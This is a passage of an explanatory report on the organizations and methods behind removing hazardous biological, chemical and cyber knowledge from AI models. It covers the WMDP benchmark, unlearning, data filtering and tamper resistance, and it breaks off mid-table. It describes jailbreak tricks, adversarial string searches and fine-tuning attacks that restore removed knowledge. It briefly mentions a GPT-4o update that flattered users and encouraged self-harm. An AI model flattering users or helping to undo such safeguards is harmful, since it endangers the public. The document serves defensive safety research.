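# The organizations and collaborations behind research on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models

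## What hazardous-knowledge removal is and who does it

Hazardous-knowledge removal is a branch of AI safety research aimed at producing AI models without the scientific or technical knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and hacking. The usual safeguards instead leave this knowledge in the model and are meant to keep users from reaching it. Most of the research is on language models, the systems behind chatbots, but some is on models of proteins and genomes. Nonprofits, university groups, companies and government institutes share the work, which few of them could do alone.

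### How a model gains knowledge, and what refusal leaves behind

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together predict what comes next in a text. These numbers are set during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The model acquires facts through this process, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, to predict many pages about locks well, it must hold a good deal of information about locks in its parameters.

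Models learn facts gradually, through repeated exposure. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026), researchers inserted made-up facts into the training text at intervals, and the model learned a little from each exposure and then forgot some of it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into a model, found a similar pattern of learning and forgetting over a whole training run, with the largest share of facts learned in the last 20,000 steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove later.

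After pretraining, companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They use fine-tuning to teach refusal, by rewarding answers that turn down harmful requests. This changes what the model writes but has little effect on what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over remaining capabilities, which a little more training revives. Users have also got past refusals without any training. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code or Swahili, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

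In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the nonprofit lab EleutherAI makes the case for removal with the example of bomb-making. A model without that knowledge would be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it answered every request.

### Three ways to remove knowledge

Suppose a developer wants a model to have knowledge of carpentry, metalwork and fitting a front door, but not of picking locks. The lock-picking guides make up the forget set, the data whose content the model should lack. Everything else is the retain set, whose content the model should still have. The hard part of the retain set is the data closest to the forget set, such as advice on choosing a good lock or repairing a broken one.

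Researchers usually judge the result by the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. They want a high loss on the forget set and an unchanged loss on the retain set. A raw loss is hard to interpret, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) converts it into the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 on a subject means the model does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, while 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

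Unlearning changes a model after training so that it loses chosen knowledge. The developer takes the finished model, which can explain lock-picking, and trains it a little more. This training disrupts the model's internal activity on the lock-picking guides, so that it no longer produces sensible answers, while keeping its activity on the retain set close to what it was before. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark* alongside their test of hazardous knowledge, works this way. Unlearning takes little compute because it starts from an existing model, but the knowledge often comes back. Roland and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to restore it.

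Pretraining data filtering removes documents or words on a chosen subject from the training data. If lock-picking guides are filtered out, the model never learns from them, so there is no knowledge from them to recover later. The hard part is deciding what to remove, as an early attempt by the company Cohere illustrates, though it targeted hate speech rather than weapons. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short phrases typical of the rhetoric they wanted to exclude, then used an existing model to estimate how likely each phrase was to follow a given web page. Human evaluators judged 9.43 percent of the pages marked for removal to be harmful and 83 percent to be harmless. They judged 0.66 percent of the pages marked to keep to be harmful.

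*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters words and pieces of words instead of whole documents, which discards less harmless text. In the lock example, this would mean cutting two sentences from a detective novel and keeping the rest. With either method, the developer must pretrain a model on the filtered data, and a second model if some customers need the missing subject.

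Knowledge localization steers chosen knowledge into a marked part of the model during training so that the part can be deleted afterwards. The lock-picking guides stay in the training data, but what the model learns from them goes, as far as possible, into one drawer, and the developer empties the drawer before release. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with three rules:

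- When the training text belongs to the forget set, only the marked parameters change.
- When it clearly belongs to the retain set, the marked parameters are off, and the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- When nobody is sure, training proceeds as normal.

At the end of training, the researchers set the marked parameters to zero. In one experiment these were only 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block of the network, so the removable part can be small. The method's attraction is how it handles hazardous text that the labels miss. Under filtering, the model learns from that text in full. Under localization, the text tends to change mostly the marked parameters anyway, so what the model learned from it is removed with them. The developer can also keep a copy of the model with those parameters intact for people who have a legitimate need for the knowledge.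 Roland and colleagues build on that idea by putting several removable modules in one model, including ones for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

The three categories overlap. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with something like unlearning. They filter the data and also add steps during pretraining that make the model's predictions on the unwanted subject worse.

### Proxy knowledge

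A public test of whether a model can help build a weapon would itself be somewhat useful to someone building one. Researchers therefore test and remove proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind, so that they can publish their results. Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbors or components of the real hazard. For example, published research on making existing viruses more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones.

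Other experiments use proxies much further from any weapon. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages. Roland and colleagues made the programming language Lisp one of their removable subjects. Distant proxies are safe to publish and easy to label, but they are easier to remove cleanly, so removing them is a weaker test of a method. Spanish has its own vocabulary, while the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

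### Open-weight models and tamper resistance

Whether removal needs to last depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Casper and colleagues contrast the reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that was drawing over 3 million downloads a month. No one can recall those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, treats it as a defining feature of the problem that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any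 time but can never withdraw them afterward.

If a model's knowledge of lock-picking has been removed, anyone who downloads the model can restore that knowledge by fine-tuning it on lock-picking guides. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore knowledge that was removed or withheld. Researchers measure it in training steps, tokens (the words and word-pieces a model processes) or dollars. It is always a matter of degree because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. EleutherAI likewise hopes only to resist tampering by people who have little data.

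Claims of tamper resistance mean little without the size of the attack tested. In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about 0.5 million tokens, and they expect that an attacker with more would recover some of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks of up to 300 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks accidentally restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

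On current evidence, choosing the training data is the strongest of the established options for keeping hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a state-of-the-art method for this purpose, but says researchers do not yet know which kinds of capability it works on.

### The chain of work

Cost largely determines who does which kind of work. A university group can download a finished model and try to make it unlearn something. Filtering and localization require pretraining, which few organizations study in public. EleutherAI says this is because academic and nonprofit researchers have rarely been able to afford pretraining, while companies, which can afford it, avoid publishing details that might help competitors or invite copyright suits. The work as a whole has six connected parts.

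1. Define the hazard and test for it. Nonprofits with access to subject experts tend to lead here. The Center for AI Safety, in its announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes how it worked with the data company Scale AI to bring together more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners.
2. Devise a removal method. University groups do much of this, such as Glarou and Jaggi's at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne.
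3. Train models with and without the knowledge. Among organizations that publish their methods in full, this falls to open-model labs such as EleutherAI.
4. Check whether the removal lasts. Government institutes have taken this up. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), measured the cost of undoing a filter.
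5. Apply the method in released models. Only developers can do this. OpenAI used some of these techniques in its gpt-oss models, according to Bengio and colleagues.
6. Pay for it all. Money and computing power come from companies, fellowships and public bodies. The cloud company CoreWeave, for instance, donated the chips on which EleutherAI developed its filters.

One team often covers several links. Li and colleagues wrote a test and proposed a method that did well on it, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data, trained the models and then attacked them. This is efficient, but it means people with their own method to defend do much of the work in the fourth link.

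### Timeline

- August 2021: Ngo and colleagues at Cohere publish their filter for hateful text in pretraining data.
- September 2021: Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, propose teaching AI systems to forget hazardous capabilities.
- March 2024: The consortium led by the Center for AI Safety releases the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), together with the unlearning method later named RMU.
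- October 2024: *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces the form of knowledge localization on which later studies build.
- August 2025: EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford publish *Deep Ignorance*, on filtering.
- December 2025: Shilov and colleagues, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and several partner institutions, publish their localization method.
- January 2026: The study of token-level filtering appears.
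- March 2026: Casper and colleagues, from more than a dozen institutions, publish a joint list of open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.
- July 2026: The software company AE Studio and Anthropic publish the study of removable modules.
- October 2026: UK AISI, Oxford, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Broad Institute publish the study of filtering in protein models.
- November 2026: Glarou and Jaggi publish *DETER*.

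## The consortium and companies behind the tests of hazardous knowledge

Checking whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge requires a way to measure that knowledge. At the start of 2024, researchers outside the large AI companies had no good way to do this and no public test on which to try unlearning methods. Companies and governments were developing tests, but they kept most of the details private, and each test covered only a few specific routes to a weapon. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for making WMDP.

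The tests use multiple-choice questions with four options, a format that a computer can mark and that researchers already used to test models' general knowledge. A model that guesses at random scores about 25 percent. One sample question asks which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growth in cell culture, and offers four mutation codes.

According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be harmless, because building a weapon means combining many facts over a long series of steps. WMDP is therefore more useful for checking whether removal has worked than for judging how dangerous a model is.

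### How the consortium made the test

Experts began by writing a threat model for each of the three fields. Each one described how an attacker would proceed and where an AI model could help.

- **Biology.** The chain runs from the idea of an attack through designing, building and testing a pathogen to releasing it. The biologists concentrated on agents that spread between people, because they expected advances in synthetic biology to add most to that risk. They wrote questions on six topics, including the history of biological weapons, research on making existing viruses more transmissible, and viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. On release they asked only about historical programs, to avoid adding sensitive detail.
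- **Cybersecurity.** An attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, delivers that code, and then keeps control of the machine. The questions concentrate on finding and exploiting weaknesses. This can take skilled people years for a valuable target, but once someone has packaged the result in a tool, much less skilled attackers can use it.
- **Chemistry.** The stages are obtaining materials, making the compound, purifying and checking it, moving it and using it. The chemists assumed that the attacker would have to work outside a regulated laboratory, which makes nearly every stage harder.

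Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about what someone would need to know at each stage of an attack. They favored questions about offensive knowledge, because removing knowledge of biosafety procedures would make a model less useful to honest users without making it safer. They drew many of the biology questions from open-access research papers. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

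The team separately reviewed the questions for any that were too dangerous to publish, and immediately dropped those that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts examined each question in those fields. The team kept 122 biology questions with sensitive information as a private set. Outside lawyers also helped check the test against US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover technical information as well as physical goods, so publishing a document can break them.

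The consortium released 4,157 questions in March 2024. On March 8 the team corrected the way it had shuffled the answers to some cybersecurity questions, after a user named Timothée Chauvin reported a problem. A larger revision on April 23 left 3,668 questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. In their notes on the public code repository, Li and colleagues say they removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long to run easily in batches and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. They credit people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pointing out the problem with the biology questions.

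The biology cuts matter more for what the test measures. At least four experts had looked at each of those questions, but their extra review was meant to catch questions that were too dangerous. People at two AI companies later pointed out that some were too harmless. Both totals still appear in the literature, and scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

Developing the questions cost over $200,000, according to Li and colleagues. The cost was high because the work took so much expert time. Every question needed an author and at least two checkers, and the biology and chemistry questions needed two more reviewers. Still, $200,000 is only about $48 for each of the original questions, which is little for several specialists' time, so universities and companies presumably bore part of the cost by letting their staff take part.

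### What each party brought

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI convened the consortium. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, share senior credit on the paper. Hendrycks was also the lead author of the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The paper's two lead authors are Nathaniel Li, of the center and the University of California, Berkeley, and Alexander Pan, of Berkeley.

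Scale AI organizes large numbers of people to write and check data, which is also most of the work of making a test like this. Eleven of the paper's authors list the company as an affiliation, including two of the three who rank just below the lead authors. The company's research arm, Scale Labs, lists the paper among its publications.

Anjali Gopal, the third of those authors, worked at both SecureBio and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Five of the authors list an affiliation with SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics. Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT research group has close links to SecureBio, is also an author. In 2023, Esvelt, Gopal and two of the other authors had studied together whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Esvelt had written an article in 2018 about information hazards, which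 are true information that is dangerous to spread. Li and colleagues cite that article when explaining why they did not write questions about the most dangerous knowledge.

For cybersecurity, the consortium could draw on companies that do such work commercially. The authors include people from RTX BBN Technologies, part of the defense contractor RTX, and from Sybil, a security startup. The acknowledgments thank RET2 Systems, another security firm. Academics from Arizona State University and the University of Newcastle also took part, as did Mindy Levine, a chemist at Ariel University.

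The consortium was broad because the work required both biosecurity organizations, with the expertise to write the biology questions, and computer science departments, with the expertise to turn them into a machine learning benchmark.

### The unlearning method published with the test

Li and colleagues developed their own removal method to show that the test could guide research on removal. At release they called it CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. It was meant to make an expert model behave like a novice. They told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and in another that it was an expert, and measured how its internal activity differed. They then trained the model to shift its activity in the novice direction whenever it processed hazardous text.

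Further experiments showed that a random direction did as well as the novice direction. The method worked because it made the activity much larger. In April 2024 the team therefore replaced CUT with the simpler RMU.

RMU acts on activations. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word or word-piece into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Write h(x) for the activations that a piece of text x produces at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) for the activations that the same text produces in an untouched copy. Let u be a random direction and c a number that sets how far to push. RMU then minimizes a loss with two parts:

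- Forget loss: F = the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set
- Retain loss: R = the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set
- Total loss: L = F + α·R

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss falls as the activations for hazardous text get closer to one large, meaningless target. The retain loss falls as the activations for harmless text get closer to what they were before, and α sets the weight of this loss. For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, the team set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

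RMU changes parameters in only three layers, and the team tried between 150 and 500 training updates. In Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 updates. Later layers then receive input unlike any in training, which is probably why the model produces nonsense.

The training never used the test questions. For biology, the forget set was the research papers the experts had used to write questions. For cybersecurity, the team collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword and had another language model select the most relevant. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. The team had also gathered harmless biology and computing text for the retain set, but found that training on text so similar to the forget set restored some of the unwanted knowledge.

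RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7 percent to 31.2 percent, not far above chance. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, the score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Three earlier unlearning methods, which the team adapted for comparison, did much worse. One of them, LLMU, lowered the biology score only to 59.5 percent, while the model's conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00 on a ten-point scale.

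The overall MMLU score hides damage in subjects close to the forget set. In the tests of CUT, which performed about as well as RMU, Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its college biology but lost its introductory virology:

| MMLU subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% |

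The same thing happened with subjects unrelated to weapons. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, the model's score in jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. These results suggest that RMU removes related knowledge along with its target. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies could give approved researchers access to the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

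The team also checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. The team then tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer a forbidden question. The attack succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but on the version treated with CUT it still failed after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours of computing. The team compared the two versions on only two questions, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

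The 122 private questions tested whether WMDP's public biology questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Models scored about the same on the two sets before unlearning, and the two scores were also close afterward. If the public questions were a poor proxy, unlearning could have lowered scores on them without affecting scores on the private ones. The result is good evidence that the public questions track knowledge one step closer to the hazard, but not beyond that step, since the private questions came from the same experts and had the same format. No such set exists for cybersecurity or chemistry.

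### What the authors did not claim about fine-tuning

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company might apply unlearning after customers have fine-tuned a model and just before putting it into service, so customers could never train the unlearned version.

*The WMDP Benchmark* includes an experiment showing that fine-tuning can undo RMU, and it does not claim that the method would survive in an open-weight model. The researchers applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Its limitations section says that an attacker who has the weights can "trivially" put the information back. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, which introduced the work to general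 readers, also said that the method "does not mitigate risks from open-source models."

In one passage of the revised paper, Li and colleagues go further and present unlearning as reducing risk for open models too, because nobody could misuse them straight after downloading. They exclude attackers who retrain the model, so the claim covers only people who cannot or will not do any fine-tuning. Such people exist, but they are not the most worrying group. Later studies of whether unlearning lasts have mostly examined the retraining that Li and colleagues excluded.

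### Other suppliers of tests, and their commercial ties

The companies with the most capable models also use private tests. These can cover knowledge closer to the real hazard than public tests can, and their answers are less likely to end up in a model's training data. Companies usually need outside specialists to write them. OpenAI, for example, worked with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific on its early biological tests.

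SecureBio has become a regular supplier of these tests. In 2025 it published a paper on its Virology Capabilities Test, written with colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere, but kept the questions off the open internet. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in the virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed, and many include images. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on SecureBio's virology questions when they released new models that year.

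O'Brien and colleagues mention this as a more demanding test of biological knowledge, but they used WMDP for their own experiments. It is hard to build a research field on a private test, because other groups cannot rerun the results, inspect the questions or find the kind of mistakes that users found in WMDP within weeks. They have to trust both the supplier and the company that reports the score.

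In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's AI work. The purchase made Meta, whose models the WMDP test measures, a part owner of one of the two organizations that convened the WMDP consortium.

Meta does use the test on its own models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a Meta model for programming, evaluators compared its WMDP scores with those of three other open-weight models:

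| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 78.1% | 64.6% |

Code World Model's low scores supported the case that releasing it would add little risk. There is no sign that Meta's investment in Scale AI affected this result. The consortium finished WMDP more than a year before the investment, and anyone with the model's weights can repeat the measurement. The investment would be harder to dismiss if Scale AI were supplying a private test, because outsiders could not check the questions or the scoring.

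### One dataset in many roles

WMDP has stayed in use longer than the models it was first used on. Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection of AI tests, includes it, and the collection's *WMDP* page gives a single command for running each part. Developers still report scores on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an evaluation using all 408 chemistry questions and warns that a difference in scores does not establish a difference in the ability to misuse chemicals.

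WMDP is now of limited use for comparing strong models. GPT-4 scored 81.6 percent on the original biology questions in 2024, and the best two models in Meta's comparison are a tenth of a point apart. The test remains valuable to people who want to lower scores, and they now depend on it for more than scoring. The consortium also published its forget sets, although researchers must apply for the biology papers. A group that studies removal can therefore take its training material, target and attack from the same source.

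The study by O'Brien and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, is a clear example. They used WMDP's biology material in at least five ways:

- **Building the filter.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the forget-set papers. After further selection, 6,178 terms made up the list that flagged documents for removal. The same papers, labeled as examples of unwanted text, helped train a second filter that judged whole documents.
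- **Deciding how long to train.** The team trained its models only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on the biology questions, and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtering experiments.
- **Measuring success.** The main measure of unwanted knowledge was the score on the biology questions.
- **Attacking the result.** To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the forget-set papers.
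- **Testing models that can look things up.** The team had a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers, then asked them with and without the abstract.

Because of this overlap, WMDP cannot show how well the filter would remove hazardous knowledge that the consortium never thought of or chose to leave out. The experts wrote the questions from papers in the forget set, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the filter on the same papers, so it would be surprising if it did a poor job of removing the knowledge those questions test. They tried to broaden the filter by having a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and by adding about 75,000 web documents to the training examples. This helps more with unfamiliar formats than with unfamiliar topics.

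In the fine-tuning attack, however, the overlap makes the test stricter, because the papers the questions were based on are nearly ideal training material for an attacker trying to raise the score. If a model resists that attack, the reason is probably not that the attack data was badly chosen.

The questions also match the papers less closely than this design assumes. In *SHRED* (2026), a study of an unlearning method, researchers searched the forget sets for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology answers but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity answers. Many matches were coincidental, with the word appearing in an unrelated passage. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge outside the supplied texts.

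Word matching is crude because a text can contain a fact without using the words of the answer. But if the conclusion is right, cybersecurity scores in particular may be misleading. An unlearning method could remove everything a model learned from the forget set and still leave a high score, while a method that damages computing knowledge in general could produce a low score and appear more effective.

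### Questions that a model can guess

A more basic problem is that a model can answer some of the questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the question is hidden and the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test-taker might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, a shortcut that has nothing to do with the subject. A cleverer one might notice that the other three do not break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and use real knowledge to choose the can.

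O'Brien and colleagues found that many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Given only the answer options, without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67 percent right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before the release of WMDP.

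Multiple-choice scores can mislead researchers about whether a method has removed hazardous knowledge. A model whose developers had removed every relevant fact could still score around 50 percent by guessing well, and the removal would appear to have failed. A method might also lower the score by making the model worse at multiple-choice tests, without removing any knowledge of biology.

The team made two corrected sets from the 1,273 biology questions. For the first, called the robust set, they dropped every question that all three models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they used a cloze test, named after exercises in which pupils fill in a missing word. The model sees the question without the list of options, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each possible answer, adjusted for length. The model cannot compare the options,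 so most shortcuts disappear. The team removed questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

The first correction changed the scores of the team's own models considerably. The two filters in the table differ in how much they remove, with the strong one discarding more text in the last phase of training:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 robust questions |
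|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On the full set, both filtered models did worse than the rule of choosing the longest answer. The unfiltered model's lead over the strongly filtered one shrinks from about 13 points on the full set to less than 9 on the robust set, but its lead over chance shrinks too. The strong filter removes about 46 percent of that lead over chance on the full set and 47 percent on the robust set, so the correction doesn't change the main finding. It does reverse the order of the two filters, but the gap between them on the robust questions is under one point, too small to mean much.

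Guessing also affects scores on the robust set. A question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong, so each model had guessed some of the remaining questions correctly. Based on the published figures, the three models would score between about 27 and 34 percent on the robust set without seeing the questions. The filtered models' scores of 34 and 35 percent are close to the top of that range, so they may reflect very little knowledge of biology.

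Two other experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. In one, they attacked the filtered models by altering their activations, and the models then did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. The same attack failed on the cloze test. The team suspects that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

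In the other experiment, the team had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers to make the biology wrong, then trained filtered models on them. They hoped the false information would make the models even less knowledgeable, but scores on the biology questions often went up. False biology should not teach a model true facts, so the team suspects that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

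Of the two corrected sets, the cloze test is the better guide because it removes the comparison that most guessing depends on. Li and colleagues had themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety," and suggested writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. Experts would then have to keep writing questions for as long as developers train new models.

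## University groups that design and test unlearning methods

University researchers could use WMDP and its forget sets as a public test and run it on companies' open-weight models. The experiments also needed little hardware. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used two graphics processors, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used eight to train a much more demanding method. Academic work soon divided into designing unlearning methods and testing whether the knowledge was really gone, although many people did both. Most of the early results date from 2024 and come from models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's, but they changed how researchers test removal and what they claim about it.

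### The designers

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) in January 2024 to test whether a language model could forget a person. They were motivated by privacy, since some laws give people a right to have their personal data deleted. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned small models on this material. An unlearning method had to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors while keeping what it knew about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

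Because the facts existed nowhere else, the team could also train a reference model on everything except the forget set. Successful unlearning should produce a model that behaves just like this one. To compare the two, they calculated a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

- Truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a correct answer

The team adjusted the probabilities for answer length. A model that knows the author gives a low ratio. The team used a standard statistical test to check whether the ratios from the two models could have come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 meant that the test found no significant difference between them.

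None of the four methods tested worked well. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the model's parameters to make its predictions on the forget set worse. With two authors to forget, no method scored above 0.05. With more authors, some did, but only by ruining the model. For example, one answer about an author's career ended in "running running running."

TOFU became popular anyway, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU is less informative about hazardous knowledge because its models learn the invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a model learns virology from many documents throughout pretraining. The equivalent reference model would have to be pretrained without the hazardous documents, which few universities could afford.

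Sijia Liu's group at Michigan State University has worked mainly on the training procedure. *SOUL* (2024), written with researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses second-order optimization and was tested on the TOFU benchmark. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss, while second-order methods also estimate how the slope is changing and use that to adjust each step. Liu also wrote a survey of unlearning that year with Stephen Casper of MIT and researchers at IBM. The survey discussed using unlearning to make open models safer.

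*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced circuit breaking, which grew directly out of RMU. The paper was a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and the company Gray Swan AI. RMU pushes a model's activations toward a random target, whereas circuit breaking trains them to be as unlike the original model's as possible (geometrically, at right angles), so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, and barely changed the model's conversation score. The method was meant to stop harmful answers of every kind, whether or not the model still held the knowledge behind them.

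At MIT, Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs a model's activations in the way most likely to make it misbehave, and the model is trained to behave well regardless. The disturbances simulate attacks that nobody has thought of yet. With Ethan Perez of Anthropic and others, they developed a second version that aimed the disturbances at particular harmful behaviors and combined them with existing unlearning methods.

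Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method from August 2024, was the most direct attempt to protect open-weight models. Rishub Tamirisa of the University of Illinois and Bhrugu Bharathi of the University of California, San Diego led it, with partners at the Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan AI and several other universities. The method first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and adjusts the starting parameters so that the attack achieves as little as possible. If θ stands for those parameters and attack(θ) for the parameters after a simulated attack, the training minimizes:

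- Total loss = a × average of T(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

T is low when the attacked model's predictions of what comes next in hazardous text remain completely uncertain. R is low when the model still does well on harmless text, and a and b set the balance between T and R. The choice of T mattered a great deal, because when the team instead tried to make the attacker's predictions as bad as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, which then succeeded.

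Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology, most of them 500 steps long:

| Method | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks (average) | General knowledge before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
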